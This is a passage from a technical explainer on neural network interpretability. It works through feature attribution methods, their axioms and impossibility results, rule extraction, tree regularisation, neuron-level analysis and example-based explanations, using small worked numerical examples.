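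The types in Yu Zhang and colleagues' list partly overlap. Rules, attribution and examples are forms of explanation, but "hidden semantics" names the thing explained, a neuron or layer. A neuron can be explained with a picture, a concept label or a set of scores, so a heat map of what activates it could go in two rows. Gilpin and colleagues avoid this overlap by giving representations their own category. The rules row is also broad, including a method that finds the smallest edit to an image that would change the predicted class and another that traces which channels were critical for one input. Yu Zhang and colleagues themselves call the result of the tracing method "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation".

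### Do rules explain more than examples?

The survey's ordering by explanatory power is in effect an ordering by how explicit the explanations are. Rules come first because they need no further interpretation, and examples come last because the reader has to work out what the example has in common with the case at hand. The survey does not measure explanatory power, and it acknowledges in its section on evaluation that interpretability can hardly be compared between types of explanation.

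Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with about 5,000 nodes in place of its neural network to explain decisions. If every question in the tree has two answers, about half the nodes are end points, so the tree contains about 2,500 rules. If the tree is also well balanced, each applicant passes through only about a dozen questions. An applicant who wants to know why they were rejected can read those dozen conditions, which are more explicit than a similar past case because the case doesn't show which similarities mattered. But a manager who wants to know how the tree treats applicants in general would have to read all 2,500 rules, and might learn more from a few well-chosen applicants.

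Size alone is therefore a poor guide, and so is the type of explanation. Guidotti and colleagues similarly note that for ordered lists of rules, the average number of conditions that someone has to check per input may be a better measure than the total length.

Under Yu Zhang and colleagues' definition, a model can be interpretable even if its size makes it hard to understand. They count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. The same goes for a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many features, as long as the features themselves are understandable. They accept that such models are not simulatable in Lipton's sense, because nobody could work through them in a short time.

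This use of the word is consistent but too broad. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) proved that every ordinary feed-forward ReLU network is exactly equal to a decision tree. Each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given input, and within a region of inputs that share the same on/off pattern, the network is a linear model. A tree can therefore check which neurons are on and then apply the matching linear model. Villani and McBurney call such a tree "white-box", though they acknowledge that finding and storing all its regions is challenging. A network with 30 hidden neurons could have about a billion patterns, though some of them don't occur for any input.

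If every tree over understandable features is interpretable, then every ReLU network over such features has an interpretable tree with identical outputs, and the definition no longer separates the black box from the model meant to explain it. Yu Zhang and colleagues count a linear model with very many features as interpretable, and such a model is a weighted sum. They therefore can't really object that the questions in the tree are weighted sums of many features and not concepts from the domain.

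Gilpin and colleagues handle the case of an enormous tree better by separating completeness from interpretability. A list of all the network's operations is a complete description, but an interpretable one must also be simple enough for a person to understand. Such a tree is complete but not interpretable. Yu Zhang and colleagues come close to this view when they advise controlling the complexity of rules, because otherwise the explanations "will not be useful in practice."

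Experiments with people do not support treating the ordering as a ranking of usefulness, though they compared short explanations and none used a tree with thousands of nodes. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes one study in which contrastive rules helped users find the decisive feature better than contrastive examples did, and another in which people with a set of rules predicted a system's outputs quickly and accurately but did worse on counterfactual questions about the same rules. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports an experiment in which rules increased trust more than examples did when people made real decisions, while examples increased it more in simplified tasks. Both types improved joint performance, with no significant difference between them.

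Other results contradict the ordering of attribution and examples. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports experiments in which people given example-based explanations were more accurate on two prediction tasks than either people or the AI alone. People given feature-based explanations, a form of attribution, were not, because they relied more on the AI even when it was wrong.

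In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each, with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would reverse the decision, and the 2021 survey groups them with rules. They improved overall accuracy, but participants found them harder to understand.

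## How do methods that score input features work?

Attribution methods are the largest group of local post-hoc methods. They give each input feature a score for its part in one output, but different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. A small function from Yu Zhang's survey shows why:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The output f is the sum of the two inputs, up to a limit of 1. Suppose someone wants to explain why the output is 1 at (1, 1) when it is 0 at the reference (0, 0). Either input alone would have been enough, because f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are also 1. Some existing methods give neither input any credit, since removing either one would leave the output unchanged, while others give each input half the credit.

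### Methods that use the network's internals

The plain gradient scores feature i by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is past the limit, so the function is flat and the scores are (0, 0). These scores are correct for small changes, but they don't show that the inputs raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In the example, the scores are still (0, 0) because the slopes are zero.

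SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise on each input has a standard deviation of 1, about 24% of the copies fall below the limit, where the slopes are 1, so the scores are (0.24, 0.24). With a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores are practically zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so SmoothGrad gives a less noisy picture but explains a slightly different function.

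Image methods often discard the sign of the feature scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early saliency map that keeps only the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's three colour channels. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at every ReLU on the way back to the input, so it can't identify features that lowered the model's output.

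**Grad-CAM** scores regions, not individual pixels. A late layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each showing where in the image one filter responded. Grad-CAM computes how much the class score would rise if each cell of a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

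wₖ = average over all positions of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ
heat map = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The heat map, enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows roughly where the evidence for the class is. The averaging can lose information. If a filter's response on the left of the image supports the class and its response on the right counts equally against it, the weight is zero and that feature map adds nothing to the heat map. HiResCAM, a variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell of the feature map by its own gradient.

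**DeepLIFT and LRP** change the way backpropagation passes through a neuron. To apply them to the example, we need to write the function as a network with one hidden neuron:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The hidden neuron's sum, z, is 1 at the reference and −1 at the input, so its activation falls from 1 to 0. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of the ReLU at −1, which is zero, so no signal passes back through the neuron. DeepLIFT's usual rule replaces the slope with the change in activation divided by the change in z, which is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The two minus signs in the network cancel, and each input rose by 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

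LRP starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. In the survey's version of the formula, LRP replaces the slope with the activation divided by z. Here that ratio is 0/(−1) = 0, so the scores are (0, 0). The network's output at (1, 1) comes entirely from the constant 1 in its formula, so LRP attributes the whole output to that constant. Other LRP rules can give different results.

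**Integrated gradients**, which the previous section applied to the spam filter, averages true slopes between the reference x′ and the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so they average 0.5. Each input rises by 1, so each feature's score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The scores measure each feature's contribution as all the features move together from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

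### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Occlusion replaces one feature with its reference value and measures how far the output falls. In the example, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0, and the same holds for the other input, so the scores are (0, 0). These scores correctly show that replacing either input alone doesn't change the output, but they don't show that replacing both lowers it.

Occlusion and the gradient give the same scores here only by coincidence. At (0.6, 0.6) the gradient is still (0, 0) because the function is flat there, but removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so occlusion gives (0.4, 0.4).

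To fit its simple, usually linear model g to the outputs on altered copies of the input, **LIME** minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores. LIME usually alters an image by switching patches on or off.

The function's two inputs give only four on/off copies, with outputs f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If the copies with one input removed count half as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a tenth as much, the scores fall to (0.2, 0.2). As the weight on the copy with both removed approaches zero, the scores approach occlusion's (0, 0). The scores therefore depend on what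 the user counts as "near" the input, which the model does not determine.

To compute **Shapley values**, we let the features join one at a time, in every possible order. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins. If x₁ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, it gets the 1 and x₁ gets nothing. The average is (0.5, 0.5). In general, for d features,

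φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

An input with d features has 2ᵈ sets of features, over a million for 20 features, so most software uses a sample of them. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, includes KernelSHAP, which works with any model. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but it gives a copy that keeps k of the d features the weight (d − 1)/[C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. It also requires the linear model to match the original model exactly at the input and at the reference. If every possible copy is included, the linear model's coefficients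 are exactly the Shapley values.

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. The calculation above sets absent features to 0, while Yu Zhang's survey averages the output over all their possible values. If each input is either 0 or 1, the function's average output is 0.75, and the scores at (1, 1) become (0.125, 0.125). These add up to 0.25, the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the average.

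Correlated features make the choice harder. Suppose a model uses only x₁, but x₂ is always an exact copy of it in the data. If we change the features separately, x₁ gets all the credit, but we have to run the model on combinations that never occur. If we average only over realistic combinations, x₂ gets half the credit because it reveals x₁, even though the model ignores x₂. Sarpong and Commey report published arguments for both approaches. Changing features separately is better for debugging the model, and averaging over realistic combinations is better for measuring how informative a feature is about the prediction.

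### Which properties should the scores have?

Because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, researchers have proposed properties, or axioms, that any good method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because the experimental tests they considered could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. Three axioms are especially common:

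- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference.

The gradient violates sensitivity. The output of min(x, 1) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x a score of zero. The form of LRP described above also gives zero, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP solves this problem. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity. Its two zeros in the main example don't violate the axiom, which applies only when the input differs from the reference in a single feature.

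DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal for non-negative inputs. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other, whereas integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Integrated gradients uses true slopes, which multiply across layers to give the slope of the whole function however the layers are arranged. DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of changes, and the result can depend on the arrangement. Sarpong and Commey list the usual form of DeepLIFT as invariant, which this example contradicts. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, that DeepLIFT and LRP violate the axiom, and adds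 that SHAP satisfies it.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| LRP (form above) | (0, 0) | Not if the network has biases | Not in general | Not if the network has biases |
| DeepLIFT | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
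| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| LIME | Depends on the weights | Not guaranteed | Yes, apart from random sampling | No |
| Shapley values (fixed reference) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The function treats its two inputs identically, so any complete method that also treats them identically must give (0.5, 0.5). On other functions, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their reference values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

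The axioms therefore rule out some methods but do not single out one. Integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from the reference to the input and always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values average over many paths, one for each order of the features, and satisfy the same axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on smooth models, any method satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores) must give scores close to gradient times input. The saturating function is not smooth because it has a sharp bend, so a method's scores can be far from gradient times input there, as 0 and 0.5 are from each other.

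### From one prediction to the whole model

SpRAy turns local attributions into a global explanation by computing an attribution map for each image in a dataset and grouping similar maps, instead of averaging them. If a network recognises some ships by their hulls and others by the water around them, the maps should form two groups. A person still has to look at each group and work out what the network is using. Grouping can reveal a shortcut that an average over all the maps could hide because it affects only a minority of images.

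TCAV scores concepts chosen by people, such as stripes, in place of pixels. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher would:

1. Collect some pictures with stripes and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer, which turns each picture into a list of numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists.
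4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. This is the concept vector.
5. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny step in that direction.
6. Summarise the results over all the zebra pictures, for example by averaging them.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the concept vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the neurons is (0.5, −0.2) for one picture, the score's sensitivity to stripes is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. This is positive, so moving the layer's activations slightly in the stripes direction would raise the score.

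A TCAV score is easier to read than thousands of pixel scores, but step 5 uses a gradient, so TCAV can miss a concept whose effect has saturated. The vector also represents whatever separates the two sets of pictures, so if most of the striped pictures happen to show grass, it may partly represent grass.

Two active methods use attributions during training. ExpO adds a penalty to the loss for unfaithful or unstable scores. Deep attribution priors (DAPr) learn to predict a feature's importance from rough information about which features should matter, and push the network's attributions towards those predictions. This could help a biologist who knows something about each gene but has training data from only a few patients. But a wrong prior could make the attributions look sensible for the wrong reasons.

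### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't guarantee that the feature doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. For the saturating function, integrated gradients gives each input a positive score of 0.5, although raising either one doesn't change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are general for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

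A feature's score may not show how a small change in that feature affects the output. Suppose two models each take one feature, the reference is 0 and the input is 1, and both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's climbs to 2 halfway and is still falling at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, but slightly increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

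The theorem concerns someone who has only the scores and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". It has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image usually meets this requirement.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Even moderately sized ReLU networks meet this requirement.

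Under these conditions, any score is compatible with any local behaviour of the model. In the worst case, no rule for inferring that behaviour from the scores does better than a guess that ignores the model.

The scores can be reliable for linear models, which don't meet the second condition. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem shows that people can't rely on complete scores to predict what would happen if they changed a feature, but it doesn't make the scores wrong as a way of dividing up a total.

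Trained networks may rarely behave like the counterexamples behind a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the methods on two tasks. One was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to detect whether the output is sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about methods that score whole regions.

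Bilodeau and colleagues instead suggest running the model on many changed inputs and looking at the outputs. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether the output depends on ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly tests whether the output depends on those pixels.

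Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a machine-checked proof of a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain the model, and complete, which here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. Retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, a lender that retrains its model could name income as the main factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

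Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it could mislead a rejected applicant, who needs to know about the one model that made the decision. Bilodeau's theorem is about what people can infer from scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as those from integrated gradients do. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe it as proving that the two properties can't coexist.

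### When can people rely on the scores?

One way to test a scoring method is to apply it to a network whose correct scores are known. In *AttributionLab*, Yang Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of such networks by hand. The main network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and outputs which of several target colours is most common, so every pixel in the coloured patches is equally relevant and the background is irrelevant. A method passed if its F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5. The F₁ score combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted.

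Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the reference was the true background, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, a common default. LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Grad-CAM found the pixels that raised the score, but enlarging its coarse map blurred their edges. These networks are simpler than trained ones and include no transformers, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The failures came largely from settings that users often leave at their defaults.

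*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found that attribution scores matched the direction of effects less well than their size, this time in language models. It applied attribution to features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many parts that are easier to interpret, and compared the scores of 116 features with the effects of changing those features inside the model. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and had no statistically significant correlation with their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41, but not on size.

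Together with the theorems, these results support using attributions for narrow questions. A gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes, and occlusion the effect of removing one feature, if the altered input is realistic. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are suitable for dividing a total, such as an insurance premium, among the input features, relative to a reference that the reader accepts. None of these methods is a safe basis for telling a loan applicant what to change unless someone also runs the model with that change. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report both the reference and what they mean by an absent feature. In the saturating example, a reader would need both pieces of information to know why one method gives each input half the credit and another gives it none.

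## How do explanations by rules, hidden neurons and examples work?

The three remaining types of explanation, which are rules, hidden semantics and examples, each have both post-hoc and active methods.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

The KT algorithm turns a neuron into if-then rules. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced it and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. As *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* describes the algorithm, it treats every input as true (1) or false (0) and counts the neuron as on if its activation is above a threshold. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights 3, 3 and −2, a bias of −2 and a threshold of 0.9. The algorithm would:

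1. Separate the inputs with positive weights, x₁ and x₂, from the input with a negative weight, x₃.
2. Look for combinations of positive inputs that turn the neuron on while x₃ is false. Either one alone gives σ(1) = 0.73, which is too low, but both together give σ(4) = 0.98.
3. Check whether x₃ has to be false. If it is true, the activation is σ(2) = 0.88, which is below the threshold.

The rule is therefore "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₃, then the neuron is on". With a threshold of 0.85, the condition would be "if x₁ and x₂", because 0.88 would then count as on. For this reason, rule extraction works best when activations are close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, explicitly assume they are and note that a steeper activation function can ensure it. In a network with several layers, KT extracts rules for each neuron and then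 substitutes them into one another until only the input features remain.

The main problem is the size of the search. A rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations. KT reduces this to 2ⁿ, because an input with a positive weight never has to be false and one with a negative weight never has to be true. With 20 inputs, that is about a million combinations instead of 3.5 billion, but each extra input doubles the number. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks, which recognised promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), had 228 inputs. Their version of this kind of search stops after a set number of rules, but it still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions.

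Many of those rules repeated the same pattern. Describing a neuron that turns on whenever any three of four conditions hold takes four ordinary rules, but only one rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method looks for such rules directly. It groups inputs with similar weights, replaces each weight with the group's average, drops the groups that can't affect the result, and retrains the biases.

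Suppose a neuron has three strong inputs with weights of 6.1 and four weak inputs with weights of 1.1, and turns on when the total reaches 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect the result, and the rule is that the neuron turns on if at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs are true. The amount of computation the method requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, rather than exponentially.

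The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples in the promoter task and 93% in another DNA task. On the few examples that the network got wrong, agreement fell to 10% and 31%. The rules were a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want to explain. Towell and Shavlik could label the hidden neurons from the start because they had built their networks from biologists' existing rules, an advantage most users lack.

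Pedagogical methods avoid the search through the weights. Trepan, which builds a decision tree by querying the network, works much like an ordinary tree-learning program, except that the network supplies the labels. An ordinary program runs short of data near the bottom of a tree, because each question divides the examples further. As Craven and Shavlik explain in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Trepan can generate new inputs that fit all the earlier answers on a branch and run the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before it chooses a question, and it always extends the branch with the highest value of

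reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that 10% of inputs reach with 50% agreement scores 0.05, so Trepan extends it before one that 40% of inputs reach with 90% agreement, which scores 0.04.

On four datasets, Trepan's trees, with at most 15 questions each, agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, Trepan's tree 81.8% and the tree learned directly from the data 71.0%. But Trepan mostly draws the value of each feature separately, so some of the inputs it generates combine values that never occur together. Parts of the tree may therefore describe how the network treats these impossible cases.

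### Why rules became local

Craven and Shavlik's networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons, and Towell and Shavlik's rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has 62 million weights. A decision tree that closely matches a network of this size is likely to be too large to read, so researchers began extracting rules for smaller regions of the input, where a short rule can still be accurate.

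*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a short set of conditions under which changing the other features almost never alters the prediction. For the spam filter and the message with two links and two exclamation marks from a known sender, "known sender" might be enough. This rule fails for a known sender's message with five links, but it still holds nearly always if such messages are rare. Adding "at most three links and at most three exclamation marks" removes the exceptions, but the rule then applies to fewer messages.

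Rules trade off precision, how often the prediction stays the same when the rule applies, against coverage, how often the rule applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defined both in terms of people: coverage is how often people think they can predict the model, and precision is how often those predictions are right. In a 2018 user study, people given rules called anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none. One likely reason is that a rule shows where it stops applying, whereas a linear explanation's list of scores doesn't.

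A rule's precision depends on the inputs used to measure it. For example, a rule that holds for ordinary emails could fail for emails written to get past a spam filter.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Tree regularisation approaches the size problem from the other side, by training a network that a small tree can imitate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, minimise

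prediction loss + λ · Ω(W)

where W stands for the network's weights, Ω(W) measures how much work it would take a person to follow the tree, and λ sets how much this counts. To compute Ω(W), they run the network on the training inputs, fit a decision tree to its predictions, and average the number of questions that an input passes through. If 70% of inputs pass through one question and 30% pass through three, Ω(W) is 1.6.

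Gradient descent can't use this number directly because it has no useful slope. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes its shape abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate Ω(W) from the weights. For the spam filter, this surrogate would take the eleven weights and biases and output one number. It learns from weight settings for which the true value is known, including recent ones from the main network's training and some random ones. Backpropagation through the surrogate then shows which changes to the main network's weights should shorten the tree.

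Wu and colleagues tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with HIV or sepsis. The trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. For sepsis, when the trees averaged 2 to 10 questions, the networks' AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than that of networks trained with ordinary penalties on large weights. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

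A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk and other young patients with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about factors missing from the data. But the tree and the network also agreed least often on this outcome, 81% of the time, so the network might not make the same odd predictions. Running the network on such patients would test this.

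The surrogate needs every weight as an input. Wu and colleagues made this work for networks with hundreds of hidden neurons, but it would be very hard with billions of weights. A single tree may also fit a network poorly, so Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, use a regional version with a separate small tree for each of several contexts that people define in advance.

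The conditions in a rule are explicit, but readers still have to judge whether the network really follows them and why they matter, as doctors had to with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

### Finding out what a hidden neuron responds to

Activation maximisation, which constructs an input that strongly activates a neuron, solves

x* = argmax [a(x) − λΩ(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and Ω(x) is now a penalty, or regulariser, on unnatural inputs. The solution x* is the input that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

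Without a penalty, the activation of the spam filter's first hidden neuron keeps rising with every link a stranger adds, so there is no best message. With a penalty of 0.01(x₁² + x₂²), the best message comes from a stranger and has 3.4 links and 1.7 exclamation marks. With a tenth of that penalty, it has 6.5 links and 3.3 exclamation marks. The two-to-one ratio of links to exclamation marks comes from the neuron's weights, but the amounts depend on the penalty the researcher chose.

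The penalty matters even more for images, because almost all of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels look like noise. Yu Zhang and colleagues describe penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and a later approach that uses a generative network to keep the images natural. The images from this later approach are easier to recognise, but readers can less easily tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generative network.

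Network Dissection uses real photographs with pixel-by-pixel labels for concepts such as "car". It enlarges a filter's activations to the size of the photograph, marks the region M where they exceed a threshold, and compares M with the labelled region L:

score = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Suppose the filter's region covers 6 pixels of one photograph and the car covers 8, with 4 shared, so together they cover 10. In another photograph, the filter's region covers 2 pixels and the car covers 6, with 1 shared, so together they cover 7. The score for "car" is (4 + 1)/(10 + 7) = 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match.

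The choice of photographs affects this score. The version that Yu Zhang and colleagues give sums only over images that contain the concept, so the score for "car" stays the same if the filter also responds to 6 pixels of a dog in a photograph without a car. Including that photograph would lower the score to 5/23, or 0.22. The method also can't find a concept that nobody has labelled.

With either method, a person still has to work out what the neuron does. Someone has to name what the picture from activation maximisation depicts, and neither the picture nor the overlap score shows whether the neuron affected a particular prediction.

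### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, and researchers call them polysemantic. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Every neuron then responds to three concepts, but the next layer can still recognise a concept from whether both of its neurons are active. If one concept activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates neurons 3 and 4, all six concepts seem to be present. When concepts rarely occur together, the network gains more from representing extra concepts than it loses through these errors.

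Cammarata's essay proposes a different explanation, in which a neuron's meanings develop from one another. A response to the letters "iy" might extend to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, someone who finds an odd mixture of meanings should look for the link between them, though under superposition there may not be one.

Yu Zhang and colleagues also report experiments in which encoding one concept usually took several filters. A description of a single neuron can therefore be too broad, covering several concepts, and too narrow, covering only part of each. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such mixtures in a network that is already trained.

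Quanshi Zhang's "one filter, one concept" method tries to prevent them during training. A filter's feature map is a grid of n × n activations. The method defines n² templates, each with a single peak in a different position, and a negative template for images in which the filter should stay inactive. It then changes the training in two ways:

- It multiplies each feature map by the template centred on the strongest activation, which suppresses responses elsewhere.
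- It adds a loss that is low when each map clearly matches one template. Technically, the loss rewards mutual information between the maps and the templates.

If a filter responds strongly to a dog's head and weakly to grass in a corner, the template suppresses the response to the grass, and the loss trains the filter to stop responding to it. In experiments, the filters corresponded better to parts such as animals' heads. But nobody specifies which part a filter should detect, so a person has to look at the filter's responses and name the part.

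The assumption of a single peak suits a head better than stripes or sky. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that relaxes this assumption about shape.

### Explaining a prediction with training examples

The simplest explanation by example is the training example with the most similar hidden activations. For the message with two links and two exclamation marks from a known sender, this is a known sender's message with three links and no exclamation marks. It produces exactly the same hidden activations, 0.12 and 0.73, and so the same spam score. It is a closer match than the original message sent by a stranger, even though that differs in only one feature. A reader who saw the original message and its match side by side would have to work out that one link counts as much as two exclamation marks.

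Representer points also show whether an example raised or lowered the score. The method writes the logit, which is the output before the final activation function, as a sum over the training examples:

logit = Σ αᵢ (hᵢ · h)

In this formula, h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer for the new input, hᵢ is the same list for training example i, and αᵢ is that example's coefficient. Suppose a spam message in the training set has activations (0.9, 0.5) and a coefficient of 2, and a legitimate one has activations (0.1, 0.7) and a coefficient of −3. If a new message has activations (0.12, 0.73), the spam message adds 0.95 to its logit and the legitimate message subtracts 1.57.

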